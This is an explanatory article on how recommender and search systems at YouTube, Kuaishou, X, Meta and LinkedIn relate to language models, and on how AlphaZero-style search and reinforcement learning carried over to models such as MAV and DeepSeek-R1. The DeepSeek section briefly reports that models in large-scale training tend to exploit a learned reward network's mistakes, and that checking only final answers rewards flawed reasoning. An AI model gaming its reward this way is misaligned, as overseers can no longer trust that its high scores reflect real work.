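Training applies the usual next-token penalty to each token of the ID, which the model predicts from the user's situation, the viewing history and the tokens already written. The penalty is multiplied by the reward r, which measures how good the click was. If the model gave a three-token ID probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the penalties add up to 2.77. A reward of 2 raises the total to 5.55, and a reward of 0.5 lowers it to 1.39, so training does more to increase the probability of the video with the higher reward. In practice, YouTube saves computation by using the reward to choose which clicks to train on, then weighting the chosen clicks equally. Engineers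 write the reward by hand, so they still decide what makes a click good.

The rival in the main comparison was the retrieval model behind most of the videos YouTube was showing. It is also a transformer, but it relies on large embedding tables. He and colleagues divided PLUM's result on each measure by the older model's:

| PLUM's result ÷ older model's result | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
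| Number of different videos that make up 95% of showings | 2.60 | 13.24 |
| Click-through rate | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Time watched per view | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Fraction of the video watched per view | 1.32 | 1.03 |

PLUM drew on a far wider range of videos, and people clicked its suggestions more often. For long videos, they clicked 1.42 times as often and spent 28% less time on each video but watched a larger share of it, which suggests that PLUM picked much shorter videos. The minutes watched per showing, which YouTube's 2016 ranker tried to predict, therefore barely changed (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02). For Shorts, the same calculation gives a 50% increase.

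In a live experiment, YouTube added PLUM's suggestions to the pool of candidate videos. The comparison group got the same number of extra candidates from the best existing model, so a bigger pool could not explain the gains. With PLUM, the number of engaged users rose by 0.07% for long videos and 0.28% for Shorts. Views rose by 0.80% and 0.39%, and YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.06% and 0.39%. PLUM evidently found good videos that the older model missed. But the older model stayed in place and later ranking stages still chose what people saw, so the experiment did not test how PLUM would perform alone.

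Training PLUM for retrieval also took less computation than its size suggests, less than 55% of what the older model used. PLUM learned from about 250 million examples a day, while the older model needed several billion.

How much did it matter that PLUM began as a language model? He and colleagues trained four versions, with and without Gemini's weights and with and without continued pre-training, and measured recall@10 on the day after the training data ended:

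| Starting weights | Fine-tuning only | Continued pre-training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from Gemini's weights instead of random ones added 0.04 when the model went straight to fine-tuning, but only 0.01 after continued pre-training on YouTube's data. Most of the improvement therefore came from viewing histories and video descriptions, which a model with random starting weights can also learn from. According to He and colleagues, the remaining benefit may come from Gemini's knowledge of language or from a general ability to process sequences, but they leave the question open.

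### Kuaishou replaces the cascade

PLUM took over one stage of YouTube's cascade. The *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng et al., 2025) describes an attempt at Kuaishou to replace all the stages with one generator. OneRec reads a user's history, which can include up to 100,000 videos in compressed form, and generates the IDs of videos to show. Its three codebooks of 8,192 entries each allow about 550 billion possible IDs. A general-purpose model that handles images and text helps to prepare the IDs, but the generator learned from about 100 billion examples of Kuaishou's data.

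Those examples came from the old cascade, since people can only watch what a system shows them. A generator trained only to predict them would learn to imitate the cascade. Zhou and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning. For each sampled user, OneRec generates 512 videos, and a separate reward model gives each one a score r that combines its predictions of clicks, likes, viewing time and other behaviour. Training then uses each video's advantage over the rest of the group,

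A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If three videos score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training makes the third video more likely and the first less likely.

Training that made low-scoring videos less likely also shifted most of the freed probability to whichever output was already most likely, and some valid tokens became as unlikely as invalid ones. More than half of the IDs OneRec generated then matched no video. Adding a reward for valid IDs raised the valid share to 95%.

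Engineers can also use the reward to change what the feed promotes. Without its usual filters, OneRec showed more clips from content farms, which are accounts that mostly repost and recut other people's videos. Kuaishou reduced the reward for such clips whenever their share passed a target. The clips' exposure fell by 9.59%, and viewing time held steady. In a cascade, the same fix would have required another rule at one of the stages.

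In a week-long live test, the generator alone did about as well as the cascade. Time spent in the main Kuaishou app rose by 0.01%, and likes fell by 2%. When the reward model also scored the generated videos and picked the best ones, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and by 1.24% in a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. The company treats even a 0.1% change as significant. This setup still has a generator followed by a ranker, so it is closer to a short cascade than the name OneRec implies.

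The comparison also overstated OneRec's advantage. At busy times, Kuaishou saves computing power by showing people leftover results from their earlier requests, and OneRec replaced part of this cached traffic. Against a version of the old system that computed fresh results every time, OneRec's gains in time spent shrank by more than half, to 0.20% and 0.55%, and likes in Kuaishou Lite fell by 1.71%. OneRec has a larger advantage in running cost, which Zhou and colleagues put at 10.6% of the traditional pipeline's. This makes fresh results affordable at peak times. By June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in the two main feeds and all requests in a service for local businesses, where it had raised the value of sales by 21% in testing.

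The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* followed in August 2025 with a simpler network that needs less computation. The new system also takes its rewards directly from users' reactions, as *Gryphon-v2* notes. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Kuaishou's shopping service, where one framework recommends products, short videos and live streams.

### The same idea with a search query

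A search engine can also use a generator, with a query as input. *UniSearch* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Kuaishou's video search. One transformer takes the query and the user's history and generates video IDs, while a second turns each video into an ID. OneRec fixed its IDs before training the generator, but UniSearch trains both networks together so that the IDs can adapt to what people search for. Through training, the first token of an ID comes to separate relevant videos from obviously irrelevant ones, and later tokens make finer distinctions, much as the stages of a cascade do.

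Chen and colleagues trained it on two weeks of live-stream searches and tested it on the following day. They measured recall@300 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the right result. If the right result comes first in one search and fourth in another, the MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, or 62.5%. For videos that people clicked, the results were:

| Layers in each network | Recall@300, trained separately | Recall@300, UniSearch | MRR, trained separately | MRR, UniSearch |
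|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.12% | 68.17% | 14.81% | 15.36% |
| 12 | 67.90% | 70.11% | 15.68% | 15.73% |
| 24 | 69.27% | 72.03% | 16.80% | 16.02% |

Jointly trained models found more of the right videos at every size, but the largest one put them slightly lower in the list. These figures compare UniSearch with other generators. Only the live test compares it with the old cascade.

With the prefix tree, 99.8% of the generated IDs led to a real live stream, compared with 51.3% without it. The software has to keep updating the tree because streams start and end all the time.

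In the week-long live test, UniSearch replaced the entire cascade for live-stream search. People played 3.31% more streams and rewrote their queries 0.382% less often. About 65% of the extra plays came from rare queries, for which the old system had little data. Kuaishou was more cautious in short-video search, which has far more traffic and about a billion videos. It fed UniSearch's results into the existing ranking stage and switched off some of the older sources of candidates. Viewing time rose by 0.213%. The old ranking module also supplies part of the reward in UniSearch's training, so UniSearch is partly trained to produce results that the old module scores highly.

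A later Kuaishou system, *UniGD* (Ji, Kong and colleagues, 2026), brings some of that scoring inside the generator. One model both writes the IDs of search advertisements and scores their relevance. To score an advertisement, the model approximates its vector by adding up the codebook entries its ID points to, as in the tomato example. The model can therefore score a new advertisement as soon as the advertisement has an ID. In Kuaishou's live test, advertising revenue rose by 5.78%, and response time fell from 13 to 8.7 milliseconds.

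### What remains of the general model

OneRec has no general language ability, and Zhou and colleagues list integration with language models as future work. UniSearch can process a query, and its two networks use the designs of the language models BART and BERT, but its published tests measure only its search performance.

PLUM is the only one of the three that began as a general-purpose model. After continued pre-training, it could still write ordinary text. Given a few examples that paired video IDs with short descriptions, it completed the next description sensibly. A version that started from random weights and received the same training struggled to write a coherent phrase. During this stage, He and colleagues also used standard text benchmarks to track how much general ability PLUM lost, but they published no scores.

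It is also unclear how much ordinary text PLUM was given during that training. He and colleagues say the mixture included general text, but their detailed breakdown gives half the examples to viewing histories and half to video metadata, leaving none for general text. They also report no language tests after fine-tuning, when the model was trained only to produce video IDs. They leave a model that can move freely between recommending videos and talking about them to future work.

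## Are the feeds people use today run by general models?

Published evidence suggests that general models mostly don't run today's feeds. The main feeds at X and Meta use rankers built like language models but trained separately, on records of what people did. General-purpose models assist these rankers by labelling posts or interpreting what users type. LinkedIn has gone further in research, with a ranker that started as a language model and reads plain text, but its published results come only from offline tests.

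### How X picks posts

In May 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, said a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the site's recommendation algorithm. Grok, made by his company xAI, is the general-purpose model behind the chatbot of the same name. The code X released that September showed little sign of the change. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that a model called Navi ranked posts by default, and that Phoenix, the newer ranker, was switched off. Bekavac and Mayer could see only the default settings, which X can override on its own servers.

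On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in which Phoenix ranks the posts. When someone opens the For You feed, the system gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the code's documentation (X, 2026). Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The retrieval half of Phoenix finds posts from other accounts by matching the user's embedding with the posts' embeddings.

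X still selects posts through a cascade of stages. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, muted words and blocked authors, and the ranking half of Phoenix scores what remains. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that the process starts with a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares that fill gaps when a later check removes a post for spam or violence.

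The ranker is a transformer that takes in the user's past actions and the candidate posts. Engineers have blocked the connections between candidates, so a post's score depends on the user and the post, not on the other posts in the batch. This lets the software store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse their scores. If the user refreshes the feed within that time, the software may show stored posts without running the model again.

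Phoenix has no single measure of relevance. It predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. X's documentation listed 15 such actions in May, and the August code has about sixty predictions, including some of viewing time. The software combines them in a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action. X's staff set the scoring weight wᵢ by hand, unlike the weights inside the network, which come from training. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative scoring weights.

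This example uses four of the scoring weights from August, with invented probabilities. A user might see a holiday photo or a political argument, both from accounts they follow.

| Action | Scoring weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Argument: probability | Argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
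| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.1% | −0.234 |
| **Score** | | | **0.147** | | **0.126** |

The photo narrowly outscores the argument. In 2023 X gave a reply a scoring weight of 13.5, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the August release cut it to 5. With the old weight and everything else unchanged, the photo would score 0.232 and the argument 0.636. The model's predictions would be the same with either weight, so people at X still decide much of what the feed favours.

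The formula multiplies forecasts for one viewer. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so many people were wrong to claim after the release that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a large multiplier.

The software then adjusts the total. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and later ones by less, down to a minimum of 0.25. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The software also raises the scores of some posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, to give them a chance of being seen. X's documentation claims that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may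 be true of the features fed into the transformer, but the claim about heuristics is hard to reconcile with the August code, which applies a series of hand-written rules to the transformer's output.

### Is Phoenix a version of Grok?

X's description of Phoenix as a "Grok-based transformer" is ambiguous, but the documentation suggests that Phoenix shares Grok's design and not its trained weights. X says engineers ported the transformer code from Grok-1, which xAI had released openly, and adapted it for recommendation, but porting code does not carry over what a model has learned.

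The two models also have different inputs and outputs. Grok takes words as input and predicts the next token, while Phoenix looks up embeddings in tables and predicts actions, so much of what Grok learned about language would be unusable in Phoenix.

The May release included a small trained version of Phoenix with two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, while Grok-1 has 64 layers and 314 billion weights. Two transformer layers 256 numbers wide would normally hold one or two million weights, which take up a few megabytes. The download is about 3 gigabytes, so most of it is probably embedding tables, as in YouTube's older retrieval model.

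X has not said how large the live model is or what weights its training started from. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists the live weights among the things X held back. Some part of the live ranker may have begun as Grok, but nothing in the published code suggests it. On this evidence, Phoenix and Grok have merged only in that they share a method.

Grok itself has a different job, which is labeling posts. In the September 2025 code, it could attach 13 labels to each post, including its topic, whether it was spam or gore, and a "slop" score. Four filters could remove posts based on these labels. The labels were off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X had switched them on. The May 2026 release added Grox, a service that detects spam, sorts posts into categories and checks them against X's rules. Its prompts are also listed as missing,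 which suggests that a language model does at least some of this work.

Here a specialised system calls a general-purpose model and uses the result, which reverses the usual roles in tool use. This makes the feed harder to inspect. Anyone can read the filter that removes posts labelled as spam, but the label comes from a model and a prompt that X has not published. In the September code, the software stored each label after Grok produced it, so an outsider who ran the model again might get a different label from the one X used.

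### What changed during 2026

The January release replaced the older published system with Phoenix but kept the weighted sum. Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. By mid-May the documentation listed one update, dated 15 May. It added the small trained model, a program that runs retrieval and ranking together, the code that places ads, and Grox.

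X's 13 August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the scoring weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cited TechCrunch. X also began letting regular posters download a file that shows whether it has labeled their account or posts. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

In October Musk announced two new models. One improves the ranker's forecasts of how long people will look at a post, and the other retrieves posts that people are likely to read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. X has not said how many users have them or how much they affect the ranking. The August formula already gave 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. In the example above, ten more predicted seconds would add 0.04 to the score of the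 argument about politics and put it ahead of the photo. Better forecasts of viewing time could therefore reorder a feed without any change to the scoring weights, and could move annoying posts up if people look longest at those, as they may.

### How Meta made recommenders grow

Language models had been improving predictably with size for years before recommenders did. Much of the current work on larger recommenders goes back to Meta's *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao, Liu et al., 2024), which introduced a transformer-like network called the Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit (HSTU).

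Older rankers used thousands of statistics that engineers had designed, such as how often a user had clicked on sports in the past week. HSTU takes the user's history as input in one long sequence that alternates between items and actions, such as a video, "watched to the end", another video, "skipped". To rank a new video, it adds the video to the sequence and predicts the user's next action. This is close to next-token prediction, with user actions in place of words.

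Zhai and colleagues had to modify the standard transformer, in which the weights used to combine information from different tokens always add up to 1. Because of that rule, a user with 10 cooking videos in a history of 100 looks much like a user with one in a history of 10, although the first has given much stronger evidence of liking cooking. HSTU, their version, drops the rule so that the amount of evidence still counts. It also ran 5.3 to 15.2 times faster than an efficient standard transformer on histories of 8,192 entries.

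The largest version of HSTU had 1.5 trillion weights and improved Meta's main measure of engagement by 12.4% in live tests. The older kind of model had stopped improving at about 200 billion weights. HSTU's quality kept rising as a power law of training computation over a thousandfold range, so each tenfold increase in computation brought a similar proportional improvement. That gave companies a reason to spend on recommenders as they did on language models. The count of 1.5 trillion is not comparable with a chatbot's, because any one request uses only a few of the weights in a recommender's embedding tables.

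HSTU has merged with language models only in method. It learned from behaviour and cannot hold a conversation.

### A large model that teaches smaller ones

A model that large is expensive to run each time someone opens an app. In November 2025 Meta described its solution for advertising, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta trains GEM on thousands of graphics chips, using people's responses to advertisements and ordinary posts. It then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which make the predictions for users.

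Engineers call this a foundation-and-expert design. The large foundation model, GEM, learns from every app, so how people respond to video ads on Instagram can improve predictions for Facebook. Each expert is a small model that handles one place or purpose. Some experts learn directly from GEM, while others learn from a middle layer of foundation models that each cover one area.

Meta transfers the knowledge in three ways:

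- In distillation, the expert learns to match GEM's predictions as well as the recorded results. A record shows only that someone did or didn't buy a pair of shoes. GEM might estimate that the chance was 3%, which tells the expert much more than a plain "no".
- GEM can also turn the raw data into compact lists of numbers that the experts take as inputs.
- Some experts reuse parts of the large network itself, without the cost of running all of it.

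In distillation, GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time an expert trains on them. If the true chance of a sale has risen from 3% to 4% since GEM last trained, the expert still learns 3%. Meta adds a small component that uses the latest results to correct GEM's predictions before the expert trains on them. Meta says its methods together transfer knowledge twice as effectively as standard distillation.

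Meta reported that GEM raised advertising conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other action that the advertiser wants. These are large gains for a mature system, but Meta did not describe the comparison behind them.

Another Meta paper, *Realizing Scaling Laws in Recommender Systems* (2025), applies the same division to recommendations more broadly. Its foundation model computes embeddings that reflect both the user and the candidate item, and lightweight expert models combine these with local data. Meta's engineers gave three reasons for not using one large model everywhere: the data shifts constantly, the apps have different goals, and response time and computation are strictly limited.

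Meta calls GEM "LLM-inspired", which again means that it shares a method with LLMs. It is not a chatbot, despite the word "generative" in its name. Hundreds of separate sets of weights also remain in service, rather than a single model, though some of them share parts.

Meta has also begun using language models directly in its feeds. In October 2026 it began letting people say in their own words what they want to see on Facebook, such as more beginner woodworking and fewer pranks. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says large language models help interpret these requests, and that recommendations change within the same session. It does not explain how the request reaches the ranker. The feature looks more like a language model working alongside a specialised ranker than a merger of the two. A closer merger may follow, since Mark Zuckerberg had said on the company's earnings call for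 the last quarter of 2025 that Meta was working on "merging LLMs with the recommendation systems".

### LinkedIn's ranker that reads text

LinkedIn's 360Brew comes closest to a general-purpose model that ranks a feed directly. Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues (*360Brew*, 2025) used an existing language model design and trained a version with about 150 billion weights on LinkedIn's data.

Most rankers take identification numbers and statistics as input, but 360Brew takes a written description. For a job recommendation, the text might identify the member as a nurse in Leeds, list some vacancies she applied for and others she ignored, describe a new vacancy, and end with the question of whether she will apply. The score is the probability the model assigns to a positive answer, much as in the yes-or-no method of reordering search results.

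A new vacancy needs no embedding because 360Brew can read the vacancy's text. Engineers can also define a new task by writing an instruction, where they would once have chosen the input statistics and trained a separate model. Firooz and colleagues tested 360Brew on more than 30 prediction tasks from different parts of LinkedIn, and it matched or beat the company's production models without fine-tuning for each task.

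360Brew counts as a single model because one set of weights did work that had needed many models. It is general across LinkedIn's ranking tasks, a much narrower range than that of an assistant such as ChatGPT. Firooz and colleagues described it as a pre-production research model and compared it with the existing systems offline, on records of past behaviour. Such a test can show that a model predicts well, but not how members would respond to a feed it had arranged or whether the company could afford to run it for every visit.

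### Why a chat model does not rank the feed

A rough calculation with invented but plausible numbers illustrates how much computation a language model would need to rank a feed. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses. Suppose a model uses 40 billion weights per token and ranks 500 candidate posts for a user with 100 past posts, with 100 tokens of text in each post. Even if it reads the history only once, it has to process 60,000 tokens. That takes about 4.8 × 10^15 operations, or 12 seconds on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

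A smaller design could represent each post with a single embedding instead of 100 tokens, and use a transformer with 100 million weights outside its tables. The same list would then take 600 tokens and about 1.2 × 10^11 operations, or 0.3 milliseconds on the same chip. That is 40,000 times less computation than the language model needs, with a factor of 100 from the shorter input and 400 from the smaller network. More chips could shorten the language model's 12 seconds, but they would not reduce the total computation, which the company would have to pay for every time someone opened the feed. The feed must also gather and filter the posts within the fraction of a second it has to respond.

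Companies therefore do as much of the heavy computation as they can before the user arrives. X's older code reads Grok's labels from storage, and Meta runs GEM to teach smaller models. In both cases, the results serve many users. Judgements about a particular user and a particular post are much harder to prepare in advance, so small, fast rankers still make them.

Feeds also have to stay current. A post about a football match may be worth showing for only an hour, and the audience's reaction to it may change within minutes. A chatbot's fixed weights would not reflect these changes, whereas Meta trains its foundation models continuously on new data.

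A text-based ranker such as 360Brew can rank a post written a minute ago from its text, so it handles new items better than new behaviour. It cannot account for people having just started to skip the post unless someone retrains the model or adds that information to its input. Retraining 150 billion weights every few hours would be expensive, and a longer input makes each request slower.

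## How did the look-ahead search of game programs enter language models?

A game program usually has more time to choose than a feed does, and uses it to look ahead. DeepMind also used AlphaZero's look-ahead search to train the network that guided the search, and researchers have since tried to do the same with language models. This approach has worked best where software can check every step, as in board games and formal proofs.

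### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value that estimates who is winning. The program uses the network inside a Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the most probable move. The name comes from older versions, which judged a position by playing random games from it. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. In each round, called a simulation, it follows the tree down to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and includes the resulting value in the running average of every move on the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games.

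On the way down, the search always takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total number of tries across all available moves. Everything after Q is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves to which the network gave a higher probability and shrinks as the search tries them. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and was about 1.25 in AlphaZero's successor, MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

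Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves, and values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win):

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.123 | 0.643 |
| B | 0.3 | 34 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.607 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.179 | 0.659 |

Move C has the lowest average, but the search has hardly tried it, so C gets the next simulation. If that simulation reaches a position worth 0.9, C's average rises to 0.54 and its total to 0.697, and the search picks C again. If the position is worth 0.2, C's total falls to 0.597 and the search returns to A.

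When the simulations run out, the visit counts show which moves stood up to examination. If A ends with 200 visits, B with 100 and C with 500, the search recommends them with probabilities of 25%, 12.5% and 62.5%, whereas the network had given 60%, 30% and 10%. AlphaZero chooses a move from the search's probabilities and plays on, taking both sides, until the game ends. Training then reduces the loss

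(z − v)² − Σ π × log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v is the value the network predicted on the same scale, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first part is 0.64. In the example, the second part is 1.72, and it would drop to 0.90 if the network matched the search exactly. A better network then makes the next search better, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

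Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating its games. It won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Stockfish has since adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3,652 in April 2026, compared with 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

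DeepMind's game programs came to need less and less human knowledge. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had no hand-written evaluation function, but it first learned from a database of human games, as *Learning to Play* explains. AlphaZero learned without human games, starting from the rules alone. Its software used the rules during search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero searched without the rules, using a learned prediction of a summary of the next position, in whatever form helped it estimate values and good moves. It still received the list of legal moves for the position on the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set records across 57 Atari video games.

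### Chess without look-ahead

In the Atari games, MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this to mean that training had built much of the search's benefit into the network.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could play chess by predicting the results of a search instead of running one. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. To play, the model scores each legal move and picks the best, without examining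 any replies.

It reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs on the same site. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, with these ratings:

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Chess transformer | 2,299 | none |
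| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | none | 2,711 |

Without search, the transformer played better than AlphaZero's network, though it was about ten times larger and had been trained on Stockfish's evaluations. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero gained 478 Elo points and overtook the transformer. The transformer was also 412 Elo points behind Stockfish. At that gap, it would be expected to score about 0.09 points per game against Stockfish, with a win counting as one point.

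The chess transformer plays without search, but it learned from the results of an enormous amount of search. AlphaZero is trained in a similar way, except that its teacher improves along with the network. The chess transformer had a fixed teacher and did not become as strong a player.

### A language model that searches

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) brought back look-ahead search. Its multi-action-value model (MAV) is a transformer with 2.7 billion weights. MAV uses the design of Google's Gemini models but started from random weights and learned only from games written out as text.

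The training data covered four games. It included 3.1 billion chess positions, with Stockfish's values for 54.3 billion moves, and 1.2 billion positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces in the starting position. It also included 126 million positions from Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and 22 million from Connect Four. Specialised programs labelled the Hex and Connect Four positions.

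MAV receives a position with one token for each square and writes a list of legal moves. After each move, it writes one of 64 tokens, each standing for a range of win probabilities. It can also take a position and a move and write the position that follows, so it can supply both the rules of the game and the evaluations of moves. On chess puzzles, 99.9% of the moves it chose were legal, as were 99.6% on randomly generated boards unlike anything in normal play. Unlike AlphaZero, MAV uses one set of weights for all the different games it plays.

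**External search.** A separate program runs a tree search with the same selection formula as in the example above and calls MAV once for each new position. It turns MAV's values for the five best moves into probabilities, then spreads 5% of the total evenly over all legal moves, in case MAV has underrated one. When MAV writes a position in the wrong format, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity so the search avoids it. This check would miss a wrong position written in the correct format, though MAV rarely produces one.

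More simulations made MAV stronger in every game:

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 1,561 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 1,602 | not tested | not tested |

The chess ratings use a scale based on Stockfish's published ratings, with full-strength Stockfish rated 3,474. The earlier chess transformer is rated 2,926, level with MAV without search. In the other columns, zero is the strength of a simple tree search that judges positions by random play, so ratings can't be compared across columns.

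Some of the gains in Connect Four and Hex may not come from search. Without search, MAV ranked moves in these games by the most likely range of winning chances, while the versions with search used an average over all the ranges. In chess, switching to the average alone added 48 points. In Hex, a conventional program also had to supply the rules, because MAV had not learned to track the board well enough.

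The chess ratings also make MAV look stronger than it is. A search of 2,000 simulations took 729 seconds, while Stockfish had two seconds per move. At that speed, MAV would need about eight hours for its half of a 40-move game. The rating scale is based on fast games that the searching versions of MAV could not have played in time, and Schultz and colleagues warn that this makes the ratings inaccurate. MAV compares better by the number of positions examined, since conventional chess programs may examine millions before each move.

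**Internal search.** Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of MAV to do the search itself by writing the tree as text. They built small minimax trees with values from Stockfish and wrote each one line by line, following one sequence of moves to its end before going back to try another. These trees made up 40% of the examples in a further round of training. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each point and how far ahead to search, and the model writes the tree and its final choice in a single response.

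In one published example, the model first prefers a move to the square d6. It then writes out the replies to its three best moves and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model played better with larger trees, up to the largest tested, which had four moves at each point and extended two steps beyond MAV's own evaluation. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of test positions. It sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly once it was winning, so Schultz and colleagues stopped these games when either side had an advantage worth about 12 pawns. Their results don't show how well it finishes a game.

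MAV cannot hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to training a larger model on both games and ordinary language, but they had not done so. They also leave open how to build a good value function for general conversation. Stockfish can estimate the chance of winning from almost any chess position, but no program can estimate as well how a half-finished explanation or piece of advice will turn out.

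### Are reasoning models AlphaZero for language?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. People sometimes call these models "AlphaZero for language" because reinforcement learning made them better at problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to test the comparison.

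DeepSeek began with a pre-trained language model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and software checked them by comparing mathematical answers with the known result and running computer programs against a set of tests. An answer could earn one reward for being correct and another, equally weighted, for following the required format. Training then calculated each answer's advantage over the rest of its group, using the same formula that Kuaishou later used for videos. It used this advantage to make correct answers, and the working that led to them, more likely.

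The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

One part of AlphaZero's method that works well for language models is reinforcement learning on an outcome that software can check, such as a correct answer instead of a won game. DeepSeek deliberately gave R1-Zero no human-written solutions at this stage, much as DeepMind gave AlphaZero no human games. But R1-Zero had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the closer precedent is AlphaGo, which started from human games and then improved on them.

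The other is using more computation for each answer. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens, although nobody had told it to write more. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and suddenly used the word "wait" more often. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and length jumped. Unlike AlphaZero, whose engineers decide how many simulations it runs, R1-Zero learned how much to write, up to that limit.

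The rest of the comparison is weaker because the rules of chess determine the exact position after each move, but no rulebook establishes whether a sentence of mathematical argument in English follows from the one before. DeepSeek's software checked only the final answer, so a bad argument that happened to reach the right number earned the same reward as a good one. The company avoided using a second neural network to evaluate the reasoning, because models in large-scale training tend to exploit such a network's mistakes.

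R1-Zero also had no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so games remain useful for training, but a mathematical problem doesn't get harder as the model improves. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all 16 are wrong, none gets an advantage for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. Developers therefore need a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

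R1-Zero writes one continuous text instead of building an explicit search tree. It may abandon an approach and return to an earlier point, but it doesn't count visits or average values. This changes what the model can learn from each attempt. AlphaZero's search produces target probabilities at every move of a game, so the network can learn that move 12 was a mistake even if the player went on to win. DeepSeek's method assigns one advantage to a whole answer, so every token gets the same credit or blame. MAV's internal search falls between the two, since the model writes its working as text but follows a tree structure copied from examples.

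### Building a tree out of sentences

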